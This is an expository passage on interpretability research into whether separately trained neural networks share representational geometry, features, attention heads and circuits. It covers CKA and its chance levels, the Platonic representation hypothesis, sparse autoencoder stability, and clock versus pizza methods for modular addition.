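Churchland called this work a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that it compared the wrong spaces. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, whereas each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as redness or distance from Guadalajara. Even with a perfect method for matching brain states across brains, one would still need to argue that matching states have the same content. They also doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose.

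Fodor and Lepore are right that a correlation between distances doesn't establish shared meaning. But Laakso and Cottrell showed that researchers can compare how two networks group the same inputs even when the networks' dimensions differ. Researchers don't need a theory of meaning to measure whether separately trained networks group those inputs alike.

### The distances inside the exclusive-or networks

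Sharing a task does not guarantee sharing a geometry. The sum network and the difference network described above both compute exclusive-or, and each has four hidden patterns and therefore six distances:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in the sum network | Distance in the difference network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 and 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0, 1 and 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
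| 0, 0 and 1, 1 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.89. The two inputs that are furthest apart in one network have identical patterns in the other, and vice versa.

The exact correlation depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the activity of the sum network's second hidden unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but stretches the space along one axis and changes the correlation to −0.58. No rescaling of this kind in either network can make the correlation positive, so the disagreement remains whatever scale is chosen.

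### Centered kernel alignment

Neuroscientists call this approach representational similarity analysis. They use it to compare recordings from brains, often with another measure of dissimilarity in place of straight-line distance. Machine-learning researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and co-workers proposed in 2019. It compares tables of similarities instead of lists of distances. Let *h*ᵢ be a network's list of activations for input *i*, after subtracting each unit's average over all the inputs. The similarity of inputs *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ, the sum of the products of their activations. If *L* is the same table for the other network, linear CKA is

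CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. CKA ignores the same changes as the correlation of distances, and stretching a single axis affects both.

For the two exclusive-or networks, CKA is 0.04. Unrelated patterns can score much higher. If we shuffle the difference network's four patterns among the inputs, so that any relation to the sum network is accidental, CKA averages 0.48 over all possible orders and reaches 0.92 for the highest-scoring order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this average, √(*pq*)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of inputs and *p* and *q* are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two networks' patterns spread. Chance agreement is therefore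 high when a study uses few inputs or when the patterns spread over many dimensions, so a CKA score means little unless we know the score expected by chance.

### Why the function does not fix the geometry

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much the hidden patterns can vary in networks that only multiply and add while still solving the same task. If the columns of *X* are the inputs, the hidden patterns are *H* = *W*₁*X*, and the table of similarities between them is *H*ᵀ*H* = *X*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁*X*. Replacing *W*₁ by *QW*₁, with the compensating change to *W*₂ described above, leaves the output the same but changes the table to *X*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*QW*₁*X*. If *Q* is a rotation or reflection, *Q*ᵀ*Q* cancels out and the table stays the same, but other choices of *Q* generally change it. The task requires only that the hidden patterns contain enough information for *W*₂ to produce the right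 answers.

This freedom can mislead anyone who infers function from geometry. In a shorter account of the same work, Braun and colleagues describe moving two networks at random among the solutions to two different tasks. Representational similarity analysis showed a statistically significant match between the networks at some moments and not at others, although the tasks never changed.

Braun and colleagues suggest that trained networks often resemble each other because solutions whose geometry reflects the task are more robust to small errors in the weights. For example, a network with one hidden unit computes *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If its task is to return *x*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ can be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. If each weight has a small random error of typical size *ε*, the average squared error in the output is about *ε*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²)*x*². The sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for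 the second. Robustness to such errors therefore favours the solutions with the smallest weights, which all share one geometry in these networks. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new examples imposes this constraint.

Such an advantage matters only if training finds the robust solutions. Shi and colleagues tested whether it does in linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. After ordinary training, no two runs agreed closely on neighbours, relative distances or CKA, either in the 48 pairs compared at each training-set size or in the 500 pairs compared in the limit of unlimited data. When the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or started with very small weights, runs agreed reliably once the training set had at least 4,096 examples.

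Image-recognition networks agreed more than this theory predicts. With 250,000 training images and no weight decay, Shi and colleagues expected that pairs of runs would not reliably agree on which images were neighbours in layers near the output, but all 96 pairs agreed. The linear theory explains how geometry can vary, but not how much it varies in practice.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

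In 2024 Huh and co-workers proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. They tested this by giving pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar patterns in the vision model, then counted how many of those ten pictures' captions were also among the ten closest to the original picture's caption in the language model. The overlap was larger for more capable models, and other measures of similarity, including CKA, also rose.

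*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that size alone can produce part of this rise. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. In these comparisons, layers had up to eight times as many units as there were pictures. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

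To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and ran the whole search over layers each time. They set the new zero at a score that only about one shuffle in twenty exceeds, and rescaled the real score so that perfect agreement remained 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Neighbour overlap needed little correction because, with ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, chance overlap in a given pair of layers is about 1% however wide the layers are. The distances to the shared neighbours still differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours.

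*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on how similar the inputs are. The paper added a global measure that compares only which inputs are linked. For each model, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same calibration, this overlap was significant in all 204 pairs and generally grew with model size.

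You and colleagues then also required the lengths of shared links to match. At an intermediate setting, where a 10% mismatch in length reduces a link's contribution to about 0.39, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to about 6%. Their growth with model size also flattened, which is better evidence than the drop itself because a stricter test always lowers the score. On this account, models converge on which inputs go together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

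The tree reveals less about global structure than it seems to because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees' other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match grew with model size.

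They also questioned the calibration that had removed the trend in CKA. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the highest score over all layers changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, because the chance level rose faster than the score. At two fixed depths, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. Two of those families, including LLaMA-1, had only three sizes each, so this is weak evidence for global convergence, but it means that Gröger and colleagues' result can't rule it out.

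The neighbour trend also depends on the method. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it.

The overlap is also small in absolute terms. In a set of 256 captioned photographs, a typical vision model and language model shared about 9% of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 4% expected by chance. In a set of 16,384, they shared 0.85%, against 0.06% by chance. Neighbours lie closer together in a larger set, so models must agree on finer distinctions to share them. For separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-410M, the overlap hardly changed with the size of the set. Vision and language models share some coarse groupings, while separately trained copies of the same model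 also agree on much finer ones.

### Separate runs of one recipe

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained four standard designs of image-recognition network on ImageNet from different seeds and compared the runs layer by layer. For each layer, they fitted a transformation that mapped one run's patterns as closely as possible onto the other's, then measured the correlation between the two sets. A rotation or reflection did almost as well as an unrestricted linear transformation, so most of what a linear transformation could match already had the same shape in both runs.

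The early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges, agreed most. Agreement fell towards the output but stayed above 0.5 in the deeper layers. Some of it comes from the architecture alone, since untrained networks also agree somewhat. But training raised the average agreement score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

These scores came from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Kapoor and colleagues also tested the networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, such as photographs with altered textures. The early layers agreed as closely as before, but the deeper layers diverged, especially on the sets where the networks made the most mistakes. Like the exclusive-or networks' answers at the centre of the square, the hidden patterns differ more between networks when the inputs are unlike the training data. A high score on familiar images is therefore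 weak evidence that two runs will represent new ones similarly.

Most of the agreement appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), well before accuracy stopped improving. Agreement between two runs of the language model Pythia-160m peaked after about 8 to 10 billion words and word fragments, then levelled off or fell slightly, even though the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

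Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared data and architecture drive the agreement between networks, rather than the demands of the finished task. This counts against the idea that hard tasks force networks to agree because few solutions work. Networks trained without labels showed the same early rise in agreement, which supports their conclusion. But a network can learn much about a task in one pass through ImageNet, so the timing of the rise doesn't fully separate learning the data from learning the task. They also acknowledge that their measures may miss subtle changes later in training.

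### Agreement and performance on new examples

If networks agreed because they got the task right, those that do better on new examples should also agree more. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) tested this with pairs of identical networks trained on separate, noisy samples of the same task. It counted two networks as aligned if an input's nearest neighbour in one was also close to it in the other.

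For a simple linear network, they derived a formula for the correlation *ρ* between what two runs learn. Let *S* be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and *α* the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Then

*ρ* = *S*/(*S* + 1/(*α* − 1)) if *α* > 1, and *ρ* = *αS*/(*S* + 1/(1 − *α*)) if *α* < 1.

When *S* is 5, the correlation is 0.42 at *α* = 0.7, falls to zero as *α* approaches 1, and rises to 0.83 at *α* = 2 and 0.95 at *α* = 5. More data can therefore make two runs less alike. Near *α* = 1, the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, so it fits the noise as well as the signal, and the noise differs between runs.

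Errors on new examples also peak at this point, so agreement and performance go together in these results. But they don't when the strength of the signal changes. With *α* above 1, networks trained on stronger signals were better aligned but had the same error. With very few examples, they were better aligned but had a larger error.

This separation is probably due in part to how Umar and Laio measured error. Linear regression produces the same pattern when the noise stays fixed and the signal grows. With plenty of examples, the error then depends only on the noise, and with very few, a network that misses a stronger signal has a larger error. As a fraction of the signal, the error would be smaller in the better-aligned networks. On real photographs, the two quantities mostly moved together. When Umar and Laio gave some of the training photographs wrong labels, alignment fell and the peak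 in the error grew.

A second comparison shows more convincingly that networks can do a task well while retaining very different amounts of information that the task does not require. Umar and Laio trained a linear network and a ReLU network on the same data from a linear task. The linear network made smaller errors, but neighbours in the ReLU network predicted neighbours in the linear network better than the reverse. In their theory, the linear network's hidden patterns vary only along the one direction that matters for the answer, so it has discarded information that the ReLU network keeps.

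### The same geometry from different mechanisms

A perfect match in geometry does not show how the patterns arise or what the network does with them. For example, the hidden patterns of the sum network can be used to compute exclusive-or with the output *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, OR with *h*₁ − *h*₂, and AND with *h*₂ alone. Three networks with these outputs would have identical distances between hidden patterns and a CKA of 1, yet they would give different answers.

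Some of the networks trained to name colours received only the samples' catalogue numbers, with no information about light. The catalogue listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows, so these networks could learn which ranges of numbers went with which name. In the first experiment, their hidden distances still correlated with those of the networks that received light readings, although somewhat less than the 0.8 found among the other encodings. In the second, the correlation was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training. The first result is a problem for treating similar geometry as similar content, because a network that detects red light and one that has learned a range of catalogue numbers can space the same samples in similar ways.

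Testing a wider range of inputs can expose some of these differences. If someone added a new red sample at the end of the catalogue, after the purples, a network that used the light readings could still identify it as red, but a network that used the number would have no basis for doing so. The unfamiliar images in Kapoor and colleagues' study did something similar for the deeper layers of image networks. But two different mechanisms could still produce the same distances for every input researchers try. To tell whether the mechanisms are the same, researchers have to examine the units and connections that produce those distances, and change them to see what happens.

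## Do separately trained networks develop the same units, features and circuits?

Researchers who study how a network produces its answers usually examine a single training run. Their findings apply to other networks only if those networks contain similar parts. The universality hypothesis is that they do. Chris Olah and co-workers stated it in *Zoom In* (2020): "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

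In 2023, Chughtai and co-workers distinguished a strong and a weak form of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all networks that learn a task in a similar way develop the same features and circuits, so a circuit found in one network should turn up in the others. Under weak universality, the task allows a limited family of features and circuits, and which of these a given network develops depends on chance. Researchers would then know what kinds of features and circuits to look for, but would have to look again in every network.

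*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically doesn't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in GPT-2 Small trained from another seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers shouldn't treat a circuit in that model as an account of the disease until the circuit has reappeared in other runs.

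It isn't obvious what would count as the same circuit in another network. The numbering of parts within a layer is arbitrary, but the order of the layers is not. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests that researchers could look for circuits in similar layers, or for circuits whose parts are related to one another in similar ways.

### Matching single units

In an early comparison from 2015, researchers paired the units of separately trained image-recognition networks one to one. Some units had counterparts in several networks and others did not. The researchers also found groups of units in different networks that covered the same few dimensions of activation space, although the individual units divided up those dimensions differently.

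In 2024 Gurnee and co-workers looked for matching units in GPT-2 language models trained from five seeds. They ran the models on 100 million words and word fragments and correlated the activations of units in different models. Only 1% to 5% of units had consistent counterparts across seeds. Many of the matched units had recognisable roles, such as responding to a particular letter or position in the text. The units studied were in ordinary hidden layers, not in the residual stream, so a rotation between the runs can't explain why so few matched.

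Both results count against strong universality for single units. But circuits in language models usually consist of larger parts, especially attention heads, which might recur across networks even if single units don't.

### Attention heads across runs

For each word in a prompt, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that word and the earlier ones, and gathers information from them in those proportions. The weights form a table with one row and one column for each word. Researchers can compare tables from two runs without first undoing a rotation, because the rows and columns stand for words, not units.

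Bali and colleagues did this for 26 small language-model set-ups, which differed in their number of layers and heads, in whether they had other layers besides attention, and in the training procedure. They trained each set-up with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each 12-layer one five times. To score a head, they took every head in the same layer of another run and calculated the cosine between the two heads' tables, averaged over 100 prompts. They kept the highest of these averages and repeated the procedure for all the other runs. The head's stability is then

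*S* = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ *c*(*j*, *n*),

where *N* is the number of runs, the sum covers every run *n* except the head's own, and *c*(*j*, *n*) is the average cosine with head *j* of run *n*.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The 8- and 12-layer models were all least stable near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, though the matches for middle-layer heads were spread over more layers.

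Two unrelated heads can score well above zero, especially on short prompts, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70% the same. The weights in the tables are never negative, and the first row is identical in every head because the first word can attend only to itself. This may partly explain why stability fell as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 words and word fragments.

The high scores in the outer layers may also overstate how closely separate runs agree. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are the most distinct. If all eight heads in a layer are nearly alike, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another run. So the drop in the middle partly reflects how specialised the heads there are. The drop is still a problem for anyone who studies circuits, because specialised heads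 are the ones most worth explaining. The unstable heads also mattered relatively more to performance in deeper layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Some of the variation depends on how the networks are trained. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues therefore trained each set-up both with Adam, a standard training procedure, and with AdamW, which adds weight decay, a pressure to keep weights small. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models made only of attention layers, while prediction quality hardly changed. Weight decay had a similar effect in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders. Evidently, several arrangements of heads can do the task about equally well, and weight decay narrows the range that training produces.

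The residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, was more stable than the heads. This is plausible, since heads may be able to divide the same work in different ways and still produce similar totals. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine between tables. These measures have different chance levels, so the size of the difference means little.

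### How many heads carry an answer

Two heads can attend to the same words but process the information from them differently. To learn what a head contributes, researchers have to change its output and see what happens. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with a procedure called an interchange intervention in *The price of knowing how a network computes*.

In the earlier task, the model has to name the person who receives a drink. Suppose the first prompt mentions Ann and Tom, and Tom gives the drink, so the right answer is Ann. In the second prompt, Ann gives the drink, so the right answer is Tom. He et al. run the model on the second prompt and record the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last word. They then run the model on the first prompt, replacing those heads' outputs with the recorded ones. If the model now prefers "Tom", the chosen heads carried the information that decides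 the answer. The researchers define the circuit's size as the smallest number of heads for which this swap works on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

They also used 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their activations forward. Each had six hidden units and learned to report, after every digit of a six-digit binary sequence, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In these networks, the researchers swapped the activations of chosen units after the third digit.

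| Networks | Runs | Accuracy | Smallest set that carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, recipient's name | 10 | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, at most 5 in one |
| GPT-2 small design, recipient's name | 5 | At least 98.9% | 2 heads in every run |
| Recurrent networks, odd or even | 30 | 100% | 2 units in ten runs, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |

The Pythia runs differed only in their random seeds. For the three runs that needed three heads, He and colleagues confirmed that none of Pythia-160m's 144 attention heads was enough alone, and neither was any of the 10,296 possible pairs. An incomplete search therefore can't explain the differences among nine of the ten runs. In the tenth, no pair was enough and the smallest set they found had five heads, but they may have missed a set of three or four.

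The 90% threshold exaggerates some differences, because a run whose best head works on 91% of prompt pairs has a circuit of one head, while a run whose best head works on 89% needs at least two. But the success rate of the best single head, which doesn't depend on the threshold, still ranged from 23.6% to 99.4% across runs. The method also covers only the heads' outputs at the last word, so it doesn't show whether the runs detect the repeated name the same way earlier in the sentence.

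All 30 recurrent networks answered correctly, so differences in their answers can't explain the differences in their circuits. How much circuits vary also seems to depend on the training recipe. The five GPT-2 runs, which shared a recipe, all needed two heads, and in each run exactly one pair was enough. No circuit size occurred in as many as five of the ten Pythia runs. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, which has the same design as the five GPT-2 runs but was trained with a different recipe, needed three heads.

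A circuit can also change within a single training run. A study by He and colleagues compared saved versions of the Pythia models from different points in training. They picked 161 pairs of successive versions whose accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. In 106 of these pairs, the size of the smallest set of heads they found changed at one or more of three thresholds. Some of those changes could come from the search, but in 33 pairs the change is certain, because one head was enough in one version and no single head was enough in the other.

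In the most closely studied run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set of heads found grew from one to five, changing size twelve times. The differences between finished runs may therefore depend partly on when training stopped. Two runs could go through similar sequences of circuits and still look different at step 143,000.

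### When the measuring tool varies

Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder starts from its own random weights, so two researchers can get different features from the same network. Comparisons between networks that use these features have to allow for this.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, from different random seeds. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160m, shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders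 with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

So even if two networks had exactly the same activations, this method would show them sharing well under half of their features. A low overlap between networks is evidence of a difference only if it is lower than the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same network.

A shared seed can cause the opposite error, making features match more closely than they would with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had trained every autoencoder in Gemma Scope from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models probably depended on the shared seed. McCann's closely matched feature directions could have the same cause.

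Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others, so a single autoencoder evidently misses many interpretable features. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the active features agreed more than those that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

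Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the autoencoders were smaller and only the decoder's directions had to match. Most features reappeared in either nearly every autoencoder or almost none, and the first group was larger.

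Switching off stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than switching off unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features were active less often, at 0.18% of positions in the text compared with 0.44% for stable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable features' descriptions and 32.0% of the stable features'.

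Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features are not just noise. Individual unstable directions did not recur, but as a group they lay in much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder. Much of this overlap could be chance, because the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable directions in one autoencoder, and it did almost as well on another, which is better evidence. On their account, each autoencoder has different axes for the same region, much as the image-recognition networks of 2015 divided the same dimensions differently among their units.

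Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that a network has one true set of features. They assume that every activation pattern is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large set. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, no other set of features can describe the patterns exactly with fewer active at a time, and any smaller set would sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

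A real autoencoder has room for only some of the atoms. Let *pᵢ* be the fraction of inputs that contain atom *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms outside the *m* most common. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a good enough autoencoder with *m* features recovers every atom for which

*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant. As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. But if atoms become rarer according to a typical power law, the number that the theorem guarantees grows more slowly than *m*. A larger autoencoder could then share more features with its twin but a smaller proportion of them. Paulo and Belrose's figures show this pattern, since 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800 and 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300. They come from different language models, though, so they are only an illustration.

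Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had matches in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. These results are good evidence that autoencoder features aren't arbitrary. But a direction could persist because of a bias that all the autoencoders share, so persistence doesn't prove that the network is built from atoms.

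They also compared the two embedding models. Of about 131,000 features in each model's largest autoencoder, some 11,000 (about 8%) had a counterpart in the other model whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more. These included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the share to about 21%. Some features therefore recur even between networks from different developers. The low percentages don't show how much the networks differ, because two autoencoders of this size trained on the same model might also learn many different features.

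In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that often fewer than half of autoencoder features recur across random seeds, and that frequent features with clear meanings are the most likely to recur. They recommend that researchers report how stable their features are.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Tools that search for circuits have a similar weakness. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words by copying what came next the first time. The search program removed one connection at a time and left it out if the output barely changed. The researchers repeated the search with words of different frequencies.

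The resulting circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. Yet connections found only in one frequency group's circuit also helped with words from the other groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Repeating the search with different words of similar frequency also changed the circuit. When several connections are interchangeable, small chance differences determine which ones the program removes.

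As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the same tests found circuits that differed in both function and connections. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits only within a single trained model, so their results don't establish that circuits from separate training runs also express one mechanism despite looking different, which would support universality. They could try a circuit on new words, but nobody can transfer a list of connections to another run, where the parts have different roles. An unreliable search also can't explain the main differences between the Pythia runs in He and colleagues' study, because the researchers tested every head and, where necessary, every pair of heads.

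The number of heads may still be a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) broke the weights of a small language model into simple components, trained so that only a few are needed for any input. In the attention layers, the components typically spanned several heads. If that is also true of Pythia-160m, one run might concentrate a computation in one head while another spreads it over three. To test this, researchers would have to compare, across runs, what the whole group of heads reads from the residual stream and writes back to it.

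*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* describes a more direct way to search for shared circuits, which is to train one set of features on two image-recognition models at once and look for those that both models use to recognise a class, such as rabbits. For each pair, a few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. This is good evidence that two networks can share a description that accounts for most of their performance. But training the features jointly may favour shared ones, so the result doesn't show that studying the two networks separately would produce the same description.

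Evidence from training also favours the weak form of universality. Tigges and co-workers followed several circuits, including the one that supplies the recipient's name, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the general algorithm stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed. The changing circuit sizes in He and colleagues' study are compatible with this, because a step can move from one head to several others and still do the same thing.

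## Can two networks solve one task by different methods?

We need to know what makes two algorithms the same before we can say that one stayed the same while its parts changed, as in the Pythia models. A function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a series of steps for getting from one to the other. One function can have many algorithms, as in the example above of sorting a list and looking for duplicates, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of device. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that computes: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm.

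### Two ways to add on a clock face

Eight hours after 7 o'clock, a clock shows 3. This is addition modulo 12, in which you add the numbers, divide by 12 and keep the remainder. Each hour on a clock face is 30° further clockwise, so 7 is 210° from the top and 8 is 240°.

The "clock" method adds the two angles to get 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. The "pizza" method finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle at 225°, and doubles that angle to get 450° as well.

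For numbers at angles *A* and *B* on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is

cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2)).

The part in brackets points along half the sum of the angles, so doubling gives the whole sum. The factor in front is negative for some pairs, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the centre, 180° away. This does no harm, because doubling turns 180° into a full turn. But the factor also sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and this shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

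| Sum | Angles | Midpoint's angle | Distance from centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 210°, 240° | 225° | 0.97 | 90° | 3 |
| 7 + 10 | 210°, 300° | 255° | 0.71 | 150° | 5 |
| 7 + 12 | 210°, 360° | 285° | 0.26 | 210° | 7 |
| 7 + 1 | 210°, 30° | none | 0 | none | none |

When the midpoint is close to the centre, a small error in its position can change its angle a lot. When the numbers are opposite, the midpoint is the centre and has no angle. The sums 7 + 1 and 8 + 2 therefore have the same midpoint, although their answers are 8 and 10. The clock method does not have this problem.

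The pizza method is nevertheless easier for some networks. Adding angles requires products of the two inputs, since cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. Doubling the midpoint's angle *t* needs only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*).

A network can make up for the weak spot by using several circles, each with the numbers spaced at a different frequency. With 59 numbers, for instance, neighbouring numbers might be 17 places apart on one circle and 3 and 44 places apart on two others. Two numbers that differ by 26 are then almost opposite each other on the first circle, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On the other two circles, the midpoint is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre. If the network adds up the evidence from all three, the first circle's failure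 has little effect on the result.

### Clocks and pizzas in trained networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the clock method in a small transformer that learned to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it failed on the rest until it had made about 10,000 passes through the examples. The network had first memorised the training pairs and later learned to add. Both methods gave the same answers on the training pairs, so only answers to new pairs could distinguish them.

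The final network used five frequencies. When the researchers removed those five, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. For each possible answer *c*, at angle *C*, the clock method predicts a score of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), summed over the frequencies. A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

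Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then showed that a slightly different network need not use this method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, so it can multiply one input by another. The other gave every number the same fixed weight. They concluded that the first used the clock method and the second the pizza method.

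The pizza and clock methods differ in measurable ways. The pizza method adds the two numbers' points together at the start, so nudging either point has the same effect on the output. In the clock method, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. The cosine between the two effects averaged 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. The pizza method should also give the right answer a lower score when the two points are nearly opposite. On a scale from 0, where the score depends only on the distance between the numbers, to 1, where distance is irrelevant, the network with fixed attention measured 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85.

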